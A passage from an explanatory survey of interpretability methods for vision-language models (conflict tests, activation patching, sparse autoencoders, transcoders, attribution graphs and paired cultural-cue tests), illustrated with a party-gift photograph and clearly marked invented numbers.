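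The scoring method also matters. A simpler score counts a failure only if removing an object changes the model's preferred answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. In the 500 photographs, removing an object changed the preferred answer in 9.4% of cases when the answer came first, so explanations that never mentioned any object would still have scored 0.906 out of 1. People also need to check the edits, because the edit and its description were correct in 88% of a sample of 141.

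A test on the party photograph needs controls for the custom as well as the gift. The values below are invented log-probabilities of the sentence "The host did not like the gift".

| Version of the input | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | −6.0 |
| Photograph put through the editor without any intended change | −6.4 |
| Photograph with the present opened | −11.0 |
| Original, with "Hosts here open gifts after the guests leave" | −9.5 |
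| Original, with "Hosts here serve tea after the guests arrive" | −6.3 |

Opening the present lowers the log-probability by 5 points, and editing alone explains only about 0.4 of this. The sentence about gifts lowers it by 3.5 points, while the unrelated sentence about tea lowers it by 0.3. The explanation was therefore right about the present, but the claim also depends on customs missing from the explanation.

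The model has to write any reasoning anew for each version, and the auditor should run each version several times to average out chance differences. It also helps to measure how likely the model is to make the claim instead of its accuracy, because the photograph doesn't settle whether the host liked the gift. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) notes that on questions with a correct answer, researchers can't separate the difficulty of the task from the faithfulness of the reasoning.

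If the prompt states a custom, the model's explanation may well mention it, since explanations often mention hints given in text. That wouldn't show that explanations also mention customs the model supplies itself.

The explanation also gave the auditor no reason to test for the custom, so that hypothesis has to come from elsewhere. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automate this step for text-only tasks. A language model reads a sample of inputs, proposes factors that might affect decisions, and writes versions with and without each factor. The method then looks for factors that shift decisions but rarely appear in the explanations. In one case, mentioning a minority religion in loan applications raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Only 12.4% of the explanations for the changed decisions cited religion.

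The same approach could produce a list of customs to test on the party photograph, but if the language model has a built-in assumption that gifts are opened at once, the list might never include that custom. People from several cultures could look at the photograph and say what they would assume about the gift.

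## When the image and stored knowledge disagree, can experiments show which one decided?

When a model answers "yellow" for a photograph of a yellow banana, the answer could come from the photograph, from stored knowledge about bananas, or from both. In a conflict test, researchers recolour the banana blue so that the image contradicts the stored knowledge, then check whether the model says the banana is blue or yellow.

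A model must be able to detect the colour of a blue banana before its answer "yellow" is good evidence for stored knowledge. It must also have learned that bananas are yellow before the answer "blue" can show that the image overrode that knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two questions about each recoloured object. "What color is this strawberry here?" is about the image, and "What color is a strawberry usually?" is about stored knowledge. The paper's analysis of the models' internal workings includes only the images for which a model answered both questions correctly.

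The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model answered the second question correctly for 95.1% of photographs with normal colours but only 17.7% of the recoloured ones. The other four models, which had up to 10 billion parameters, scored between 21.7% and 55.7% on the recoloured photographs. The models mostly reported the colour in the image even though the question asked for the usual colour.

### Copying activations from one run to another

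A conflict test measures only the model's answer, so researchers use activation patching to find the internal numbers that produced it. The researcher first runs the model on a clean input, such as the yellow banana, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on an altered input, the blue banana. In a third run, the researcher uses the blue banana again but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved from the clean run. Every later step then uses the copied value.

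The usual measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yellow" divided by the probability of "blue". The values below are invented.

| Run | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (yellow banana) | +3 | 20 to 1 for "yellow" |
| Altered (blue banana) | −2 | 7 to 1 for "blue" |
| Altered, with one activation copied from the clean run | +1.5 | 4.5 to 1 for "yellow" |

The score that Lietzow and colleagues use is the fraction of the difference that the copied activation restores:

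recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 70%

This doesn't mean that the activation is responsible for 70% of the answer, because another activation that carries the same information or passes it on might also restore 70%. The score also doesn't measure the effect of anything the two runs share. Both images show a banana, so any knowledge that the banana's shape or the word "banana" brings up is present in both runs. Copying activations between them therefore mainly traces the colour in the image.

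### Arbitration failure

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 493 images of objects in unusual colours and 727 images of two objects whose usual size order was reversed. The size results are less reliable, because answers to "Which is bigger?" and "Which is smaller?" were consistent with each other only about half the time.

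On the colour images, the models favoured the colour shown in 58% to 96% of cases. The paper's two possible explanations for the rest are that the model did not encode the blue (perceptual blindness) and that it encoded the blue but still answered "yellow" (an arbitration failure).

The researchers trained linear probes to read the object's colour from the activations of the seven smaller models. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was at least 0.865 a tenth of the way through the layers and at least 0.987 halfway through. The probes' average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between cases where the model followed the image and cases where it followed stored knowledge. The probes could therefore still read the colour when the model answered wrongly, so a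 failure to perceive the colour is unlikely to explain most of these errors.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also applied each model's final output step to its intermediate layers, to see which answer scored higher at each layer. "Blue" permanently overtook "yellow" between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. Across the seven smaller models, the success rate correlated strongly with the size of the lead in the last layer (0.85) and weakly with how strongly the model encoded the colour change (0.20). The first correlation is nearly circular, since an answer counted as a success if the image's colour was ahead in the last layer.

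Next, they used activation patching on nine of the models, with 100 colour images for each model. They copied activations at one layer from the run on the normal photograph into the run on the recoloured one.

| Activations copied | Answers that changed from the colour shown to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

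This experiment shows that the image tokens carried the colour information at that layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues present it as causal evidence for their account, but it doesn't show that stored knowledge can override that information. The copied activations came from a photograph of a yellow banana, so copying all the image tokens is much like swapping the photograph partway through the model. "Yellow" could then be a correct report of the copied colour. No answer changed in the opposite direction, as one would expect, because every patch brought in the usual colour.

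Finally, the researchers tried to correct the errors by adding a vector to the activations at every position. In the simpler of two versions, the vector was the average difference between activations for recoloured and normal images. On 293 test images, this version raised the share of answers that followed the image by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points in three models. Even at the best of the five layers tried for each model, it corrected at most about a third of the errors. Steering InternVL2 at its third layer raised the share by up to 3.8 points, but steering it at the layer where "blue" overtook "yellow" raised it by at most 0.3. So the layer where a decision becomes readable may be a poor place to change it.

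### Heads that bring in stored knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues patched between runs that had the same recoloured image but different questions, one asking for the colour shown and the other for the usual colour. They patched one attention head at a time at the last position and found that between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads stood out.

Most of these heads, when copied from one run into another, pushed the answer towards that of the first run. Setting the outputs of this group to zero changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the image, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour shown. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the image supplies the answer by default, and that stored knowledge overrides it only through these heads. The pattern was similar but weaker for other kinds of conflict, such as a snowplough clearing sand (38% to 59% and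 4% to 14%), though those tests used only 17 to 33 images per model.

The heads might instead respond to the wording of the question. A head that passed on the word "usually" could produce similar results without comparing the image with anything. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a test that pairs each of the two questions with both normal and recoloured images. A head that settles conflicts should have an extra effect when the colour in the image differs from the usual colour, beyond the separate effects of the question and the image.

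The two colour studies also seem to disagree about patching the last position, which had almost no effect in one and a large effect in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from which layer was patched. In the experiments of Lietzow and colleagues, most of the effect built up in the second half of the network, when the last position has already collected the information needed for the answer. If a researcher patches it earlier, information about the blue can still reach that position from the image tokens in later layers.

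### Attention to the right region

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined models' attention to images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers, the marked regions received more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) similarly reports that a model shown altered images, such as three-legged animals, attended to the right part of the image but often gave a wrong or biased answer.

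High attention doesn't show what information the model took from a region. Liu and colleagues therefore darkened the parts of the image that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models and four datasets that test reading text in images.

This fits their view that models find the evidence but don't use it properly, but darkening the surroundings may also make small print easier to read. For four of the eight models, the attention maps came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of technical problems. Those four include the model with the largest gain, 11.1 points, so its improvement doesn't show that it had found the evidence itself. Most of these questions don't set the image against stored knowledge, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that stored knowledge overrode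 the image.

Training can change how a model uses an image. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to play simple visual games and probed it during training. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, a probe for the number of holes in the ice stayed between 66% and 69% accurate on the vision encoder's output, while accuracy at a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to a peak of 93%. Increasing the original model's attention to image tokens, without the training, reproduced part of the improvement in its answers.

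These results suggest that the language model learned to use the image better. But even before training, the probe was more accurate in the language model than in the encoder, so the probe must have missed information in the encoder's output. A flat probe score is therefore weak evidence about what an encoder can detect.

### Language bias and the form of the evidence

Language bias is a model's tendency to follow expectations raised by text when the image contradicts them. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, studied it with incomplete captions. In one photograph, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The caption reads "Some women are playing ___ on the beach", and a biased model fills the blank with "volleyball".

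Researchers compared cases in which a model kept a wrong word it had chosen from the text alone with cases in which the photograph led it to correct the word. In both kinds of case, they asked further questions about the photograph.

| What the questions test | Example | Average gap between corrected and biased cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence | Is soccer being played? | 9.8 points |
| Linking it to the right people | Are the women playing soccer? | 10.7 points |
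| Rejecting the misleading alternative | Are the women playing volleyball? | 33.7 points |

The large gap in the last row suggests that many models fail to rule out the tempting alternative. But asking a model whether the women are playing volleyball, just after it filled the blank with "volleyball", partly repeats the first question. So the gap may reflect consistency between the two answers more than an earlier step that caused the error.

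When a model answered all these questions correctly, it also completed the caption correctly 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the strength of the expectation. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when the text alone made the wrong word at least 99 times as likely as the right one. Fang and colleagues also found captions where a small change of wording, such as "holding in front of her" instead of "holding up to her", changed the completion. They offer these captions as proof that expectations from text can override correctly recognised evidence, but not as an estimate of how often this happens.

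Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, kept the content of the evidence the same and changed only its form. They asked 13 models factual questions without any evidence, five times each, and kept those that a model answered the same way every time. They then supplied a passage that contradicted this answer, either as text or as a picture of the same text. If a model follows the picture in a share I of cases and the text in a share T, its preference is

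100 × (I − T) / (I + T).

On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +43, meaning it followed the picture 2.5 times as often as the text. All ten open models scored within 10 points of zero. When a model received a text and a picture that supported different answers, their order often mattered more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −69 with the text last and +74 with the picture last, and 8 of the 13 models switched preference this way. On another dataset, preparing the same Qwen model's images the way LLaVA does moved its single-passage score from +10 to −37.

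These results show why a single conflict test can't establish whether a model generally relies more on images or on text. The test images were pictures of text, though, so the numbers don't apply to photographs of parties.

The studies mostly agree that models can encode or attend to visual evidence and still answer incorrectly, but they disagree about where the failure happens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues place it after encoding, when possible answers compete. Liu and colleagues place it after attention has found the evidence, and Fang and colleagues find the largest gap when the model must reject a misleading alternative. Lietzow and colleagues mainly describe the opposite error, in which the model follows the image although the question asks for stored knowledge. All of these failures could occur in the same model, because the experiments use different questions and measure different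 things.

### Backup components

Ablation can understate how much a component matters, because other components can make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a text-only language model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

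Suppose a layer directly adds 3 points to the score for "yellow". If later layers make up 70% of the loss when it is removed, the score falls by only 0.9, which is the layer's total effect. An auditor who saw only this fall would underestimate the layer's role in the intact model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation for single attention heads in several models. Redundant evidence in the input can also hide a dependence, but this compensation happens inside the model and may appear only after the layer is removed.

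When Lietzow and colleagues removed their group of heads, answers about the visible colour hardly changed. Those heads may play no part in such answers, or other heads may have compensated for their removal. When the researchers instead chose heads by changing the image and keeping the question fixed, removing them changed up to 40.6% of these answers in one model. So at least some models also depend on particular heads to report what is in the image, which complicates the claim that images supply the answer by default. To check for compensation, an auditor can measure what the remaining components contribute before and after heads are removed.

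### When the image and stored knowledge agree

Most photographs an auditor checks won't contradict what the model has learned, and conflict tests may not apply to them. The patching example shows why, since two hypothetical models could both produce its log-odds of +3 for the yellow banana and −2 for the blue one.

| Photograph | Model A adds the two sources | Model B switches between them |
|---|---|---|
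| Yellow banana | 2.5 from the image + 0.5 from stored knowledge = 3 | 3 from stored knowledge |
| Blue banana | −2.5 from the image + 0.5 from stored knowledge = −2 | −2 from the image |
| Greyscale banana | 0 from the image + 0.5 from stored knowledge = 0.5 | 3 from stored knowledge |

Model B uses stored knowledge unless the object has a visibly unusual colour. Both models follow the image in the conflict test, but on the ordinary photograph A relies mainly on the image, while B answers from stored knowledge. The greyscale photograph distinguishes the two models, provided that the model being tested treats grey as missing colour rather than another unusual colour.

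Fang and colleagues raise a related concern about whether models process counterfactual images as researchers assume. The strawberry results also show that a correct answer can reveal little about whether a model used the image or stored knowledge. The smallest Qwen model was right about the usual colour for 95.1% of normal photographs but only 17.7% of recoloured ones, which suggests that many of its correct answers on the normal photographs came from the image.

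The gift example also differs because the wrapped present and the assumption about hosts support the claim together instead of competing. An auditor could state a different custom in the prompt, but that would create a conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge and leave the photograph unchanged. A model that always reports a blue banana's colour correctly could still misread the wrapped present in Jakarta.

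## Can separated features and circuit maps undo the mixing?

Another approach can be used even when the image and stored knowledge agree. Researchers break the model's activations into separate features, estimate which features influenced which others while the model produced an answer, and draw the result as a graph. If this worked perfectly, an auditor could check whether a feature for "hosts open gifts at once" was active and what it affected.

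### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another model, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Together, the columns form a dictionary. Training minimises

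loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ,

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, whose strength is λ. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild h from thousands of features at once, which would separate nothing. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could get around the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions.

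The penalty also makes activations too small. If h is exactly 4 times one feature's direction, the loss is (4 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 4 − λ/2 instead of 4. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

Both versions rest on the assumption that the explanation with the fewest features is the right one. In the pentagon of five party features, a wrapped present and lit candles together gave the same vector as an unhappy host at a strength of 0.62. An autoencoder that had learned exactly the right five directions would rebuild this vector from the unhappy host alone, with a penalty of 0.62λ, rather than from the present and the candles at a strength of 1 each, with a penalty of 2λ.

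An autoencoder also wouldn't solve the earlier problem of unopened presents that always appeared with batik shirts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no training objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate features that always occur together.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how a layer produced them. A transcoder imitates what a layer computes, usually its feed-forward step. It takes the step's input x and tries to match the step's output:

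z = ReLU(Ex + b)

feed-forward(x) ≈ Dz + c

The reconstruction error is now the squared distance between the two sides of the second line. Each row of E shows which input pattern activates a feature, and each column of D shows what that feature adds to the running vector.

An autoencoder might show that a feature for "unwanted gift" is active after layer 15, while a transcoder might show that the layer adds "unwanted gift" to its output in response to "wrapped present" in its input.

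### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the influences on one output token for one input. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

To compute the edges, researchers run the model once and then hold its attention weights and normalisation factors (which rescale vectors between steps) at the values from that run. The connections between features are then linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

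A = a × (e·Jd).

Here a is the source's activation, and d is the direction it adds to the running vector. The matrix J describes how a change at the source's layer and position carries through to the target's layer and position, and e is the direction the target responds to. The expression in brackets is therefore the source's linear effect on the target. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the ReLU, apart from constant terms.

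An auditor uses a hypothetical graph for the party photograph to find out why the model's next token after "The host did" is "not". One path starts at the image patches showing the box and activates a feature for "wrapped present". The other starts at the word "party" in the question and activates a feature for "hosts open gifts at once", which comes from stored knowledge. Both paths lead to a feature for "unwanted gift".

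| Input to "unwanted gift" | Activation × effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrapped present" | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Hosts open gifts at once" | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Constant term | | −2.5 |
| Total | | 1.0 |

If "unwanted gift" has an effect of 2 on the score for "not", it adds 1.0 × 2 = 2 points. The edges make the two sources look like separate contributions of 2.0 and 1.5. But without either one, the total falls below zero, the ReLU sets it to zero and the 2 points disappear. The auditor would have to switch the features off to discover that the 2 points depend on both.

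The model might also lack a feature for the norm. If training text often paired unopened presents with disappointed hosts, "wrapped present" could have an effect of 0.875 on "unwanted gift". Its contribution would be 4 × 0.875 = 3.5, and the total would again be 1.0. The graph would then contain only the path from the image, and the strength of one edge would encode the assumption. An auditor who read only the node labels would miss it.

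Holding the attention weights fixed also hides what made the model attend where it did. If the word "party" made the model attend to the box, the graph would not show that influence.

### Circuit tracing in Gemma

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied these tools to Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. They trained a transcoder with 163,840 features for each of the language model's 34 layers, using text, captioned photographs and questions about images. Each transcoder could use only its 48 most active features for each token.

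To label a feature, the researchers looked at the texts and images that activated it most, together with maps of where the vision encoder attended. Human experts then grouped features that seemed to do the same thing into larger nodes, producing a simplified graph called a circuit.

Given a photograph of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered five. The graph contained no feature for the number six or for six objects, but it did contain a path from the image tokens, through features for the look of a hand and the number five, to the token "5". Yang and colleagues suggest that either the vision encoder failed to represent the sixth finger well enough or the model ignored it. A missing feature is weak evidence for either explanation, because the researchers prune their graphs and the dictionary may be incomplete.

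As in the gift example, the model seems to have used what is normally true of hands instead of counting. The assumption appears as a link from "hand" to "five", much like the single edge in the second version of the gift graph.

Other graphs contained associations that went beyond what the picture showed. A photograph of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles, and one of a sea otter activated features for sea lions and for the Pacific coast from California to Japan. The graphs also suggest that features combining how a thing looks with what it means appear only from about layer 20, although the researchers found signs of earlier mixing for numerals.

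To test a circuit, the researchers gave the model a photograph of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They turned down the features for the look of Mars and turned on features from the graph of an Earth photograph. The later features and the output then changed to ones related to Earth. So these features can control the answer, but replacing a whole group of them is a little like swapping the photograph, and it provides little evidence about whether each edge in the graph is right. The researchers judged such tests by reading the outputs, and they acknowledge that the amount of manual work makes the method hard to evaluate quantitatively.

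The manual work also leaves room for the experts' own assumptions. The researchers collected 30 more pictures of sea otters, which made the features easier to interpret. An auditor could do the same with pictures of parties, but if all the pictures came from places where hosts open gifts right away, the auditor might not be able to tell whether a feature represents an unopened present or an unwanted one.

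### Grounding and hallucinations

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the same Gemma model. Both had 40,960 features per layer, of which 64 could be active for each token. To score an image patch, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by how much a small step in that feature's direction would change the score of a caption word, then added up the results.

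Damianos and colleagues then removed the ten highest-scoring patches. In the examples they show, removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those chosen with autoencoders. They don't report averages for this comparison, so it is unclear how large or consistent the advantage is.

As a control, the researchers paired photographs with questions that don't need an image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top patches had almost no effect on the answer, but removing any other patches would probably have had just as little effect. The graphs for these questions showed very few connections between the image and the answer, which is better evidence that the method doesn't invent visual support.

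The team also tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination. They used 150 answers, 50 labelled correct and 100 labelled hallucinated with GPT-5's help, and described each graph with five numbers, such as the average length of its paths. The differences were small. Influence travelled an average of 69.6 token positions in graphs for correct answers and 64.5 in graphs for hallucinated ones. A simple classifier using all five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier might help an auditor decide which answers to check first, but it doesn't identify the assumption behind any of them.

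In a test on 10,000 samples from a set of captioned photographs, only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to a single token. About half responded to between 21 and 100 tokens, and 45 responded to all 2,413. These counts exaggerate the mixing, because a feature that responds to "gift", "present" and "parcel" may still have a single meaning. But the 45 features that responded to every token can't identify any particular observation or norm.

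### What the dictionary leaves out

The transcoders of Damianos and colleagues left an average of 4.9% of the variance in each layer's output unexplained. We can't tell from this average what the unexplained part contains, and it could include information about a custom that rarely appeared in the training data. The researchers note that their data may not cover less common links between images and words.

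Small errors can also build up across layers. Barez and colleagues describe a test of cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer text model. This kind of transcoder needs more compute, and its features can add to the output of their own layer and every later one. When these transcoders replaced all of the model's feed-forward steps, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the prompts.

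Researchers can correct the difference for a single prompt by adding back the missing part at each layer, which the error nodes represent. The graph then matches the model's activations exactly, but the error nodes have no labels. If the norm about gifts were in the missing part, the auditor would see an influence from an unlabeled source.

This affects the Mars experiment too. Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on a version of Gemma whose feed-forward steps they had replaced with transcoders, so the original model might respond differently.

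### Different dictionaries and different circuits

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to a partner in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions.

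In a dictionary of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small text model, 42% of the features were shared across training runs, compared with 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features had clear meanings, so a single training run probably misses some interpretable features.

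The overlap was greater for autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than for those that keep the k largest activations, and it fell as dictionaries grew. Both Gemma studies used large dictionaries and kept the k largest activations. But they used transcoders on a vision-language model, so the percentages may not apply to them.

Good reconstruction doesn't rule out this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one set-up only 2% of the features matched, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

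Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional spaces that reappear between runs. This partly defends the method, because two dictionaries that choose different axes might still agree on the plane containing them. Agreement on the plane would be enough to establish that the model encodes something about gifts and disappointment, but an auditor needs to separate "unopened" from "unwanted", and these could be two axes in the same plane.

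Features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite a result by Leask and colleagues that no set of basic features stays the same at every size. A larger dictionary might split "wrapped present" into several kinds of present. Sometimes a specific feature also activates in place of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. In the same way, "wrapped present" could stay inactive for a red gift envelope, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't detected the gift.

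Even with a fixed set of features, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. As before, w is 1 for a wrapped present and n is 1 for a custom of opening gifts at once. Two small circuits both support the claim only when w and n are both 1:

| Wrapped (w) | Open at once (n) | ReLU(w + n − 1) | n − ReLU(n − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
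| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The first circuit detects a present that should be open but isn't. The second starts from the custom and subtracts a feature that is active when the host has followed it. No test that changes only the photograph and the stated custom can distinguish these circuits. A model could also contain both, and switching off one might hardly change the answer. Barez and colleagues give such redundant paths as one reason circuits rarely turn out to be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

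Circuits also vary with the search method. ACDC, an automated method, works backwards from the output and removes edges whose effect is below a chosen threshold. The circuit it finds can change with the threshold and the order in which it tests the edges.

### Labels that describe when a feature is active

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most, but its effect on the output may not match that name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this on text-only models by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the running vector.

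One feature in Gemma-2-2B was most active in passages where the model pointed out that it was an AI. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction at a moderate strength, the share of answers with such disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the feature's label would suggest. The text remained coherent, but the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect.

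The researchers found a similar switch in a Qwen model, but most of the steered text was repetitive. In a planned check of 50 Qwen features, they found no further case in which the text stayed coherent. So the Gemma result shows that a feature's label can fail to describe its effect, but not how often this happens. In the gift graph, a feature labelled "unwanted gift" because it responds to untouched presents might make the model write about politeness.

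### Testing a partial map

An incomplete graph can still suggest experiments. If it contains a feature for "wrapped present" with activation z, an auditor can set that activation to a new value v by changing the running vector:

h → h + (v − z)d,

where d is the feature's direction. This edit also works in the original model. It leaves the rest of the vector alone, including anything the dictionary failed to explain, so it doesn't require a complete dictionary. Nor does the feature have to be the only correct way of dividing up the activations. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful breakdown of the activations rather than a full list of what the model uses.

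Barez and colleagues list three properties to check. A feature is necessary if switching it off removes the behaviour, sufficient if switching it on alone produces the behaviour, and specific if its effects match its label. For the party photograph, switching off the "wrapped present" feature should make the claim "The host did not like the gift" less likely but have little effect on a claim about the balloons.

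An auditor who suppresses features needs to compare the effect with that of suppressing random directions, just as ablating neurons requires a random control. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of a Qwen model together, the model wrote meaningless codes instead of the content in 7 of 72 answers, including recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. This happened in 1 of 90 answers when they suppressed only one of the features with an edit of similar size, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The joint effect therefore didn't come just from the size of the edit, and testing one feature at a time might have missed it.

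Testing the assumption is harder if it exists only as an edge. Switching off "wrapped present" would remove the observation along with everything the model infers from it. With path patching, which replaces the signal along a single connection, the auditor could block the signal from "wrapped present" to "unwanted gift" and leave the feature's other connections intact. If the model still describes the present as wrapped but becomes much less likely to claim that the host disliked it, the claim depends on that link.

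This still wouldn't show that the link represents a custom about hosts. It could be a general association between unopened things and lack of interest, which would also affect claims about an unread letter or an untouched meal. The auditor could block the link to see whether those claims change, and could also check whether the link weakens when the prompt states that hosts wait until their guests have left.

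## How can a hidden cultural assumption be found from answers and training data?

Anyone who can run a model can change the input and see whether the answer changes. If the training text is public, an auditor can also search it for the source of an assumption. To block the link from "wrapped present" to "unwanted gift", however, the auditor needs access to the model's activations.

### Changing one cultural cue at a time

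A paired test compares a model's answers to two inputs that differ in a single cultural cue. For the party photograph, the auditor could name a country in the prompt, ask the question in another language, or edit one visual cue, such as a guest's shirt. The auditor would keep the present wrapped and the host's expression the same. The table shows possible results for the claim "The host did not like the gift".

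| Change | If the claim becomes less likely | If the claim stays as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Add "This party is in Indonesia" | The claim depends on something the model associates with Indonesia, possibly its gift customs | The model may not know the custom, may not apply it, or may rely on the host's face |
| Ask in Indonesian | The model may take the language as a sign of the culture, or may understand the question less well | The model may use the same default in both languages |
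| Replace a plain shirt with a batik one | The model may infer a culture from clothes | The model may not recognise batik, or may not connect it with gifts |

Repeating the test with an opened present rules out some of these explanations. In the invented figures used earlier, the effect of the wrapping shrank from 5 points to 2 when the prompt named Indonesia. If naming a country only made the model less willing to write unflattering claims, the claim should have become less likely by the same amount for both photographs, and the effect would have stayed at 5. The auditor should also name a country where hosts usually open gifts at once. If the effect shrinks there too, the model is probably not applying a custom specific to Indonesia.

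Even a change in the right direction doesn't show that the model has the norm right. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can respond strongly to a group's label but exaggerate how much the group differs from others. For a claim about how common a custom is, the standard they describe is

P_model(answer | question, group) ≈ P_human(answer | question, group).

Suppose 70% of Indonesian hosts in a survey say they would wait until their guests had left, but the model predicts this 99% of the time. The country's name has led the model to predict the custom, but also to exaggerate how common it is, as a stereotype does. The auditor could not discover the exaggeration without the survey.

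### Naming a culture or leaving it implicit

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the local knowledge, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

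Seven models answered text-only questions with two options, such as which of two names is more common locally. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy in English with a sentence like "I live in Turkey" and its accuracy in Turkish with no country named. The same comparison was made for Russian, French and Bengali. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, at 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version.

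This comparison changes both the language and the mention of a country, so a model's weak Bengali could account for part of the largest gap. The missing cultural cue also seems to matter, because the gap shrank sharply when Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word from the culture, such as the name of a local dish, city or currency, in front of the question.

A prompt that names no country may still contain a strong cultural cue. If the user gives the price of a present in rupiah, Indonesia's currency, the model may already have stopped using its default cultural assumption before the auditor adds the country's name. Adding the name would then change the answer little, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that culture doesn't affect the model's answers.

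The default also isn't simply American, since the models did worse on questions about the United States with a plain English prompt than with one that named the country. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that English is too widely used to point to one place. When the prompt gave no cultural context, GPT-4o often avoided assuming one, declining to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. An auditor who makes the model choose between "liked" and "did not like" would miss this behaviour, even though "The photograph doesn't show" may be the best answer about the host.

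Adding "Indonesia" to the prompt can also introduce assumptions that the original answer did not contain. When the models wrote short stories, naming the culture made the stories more alike and, according to a language model acting as judge, more stereotypical.

### Changing the language

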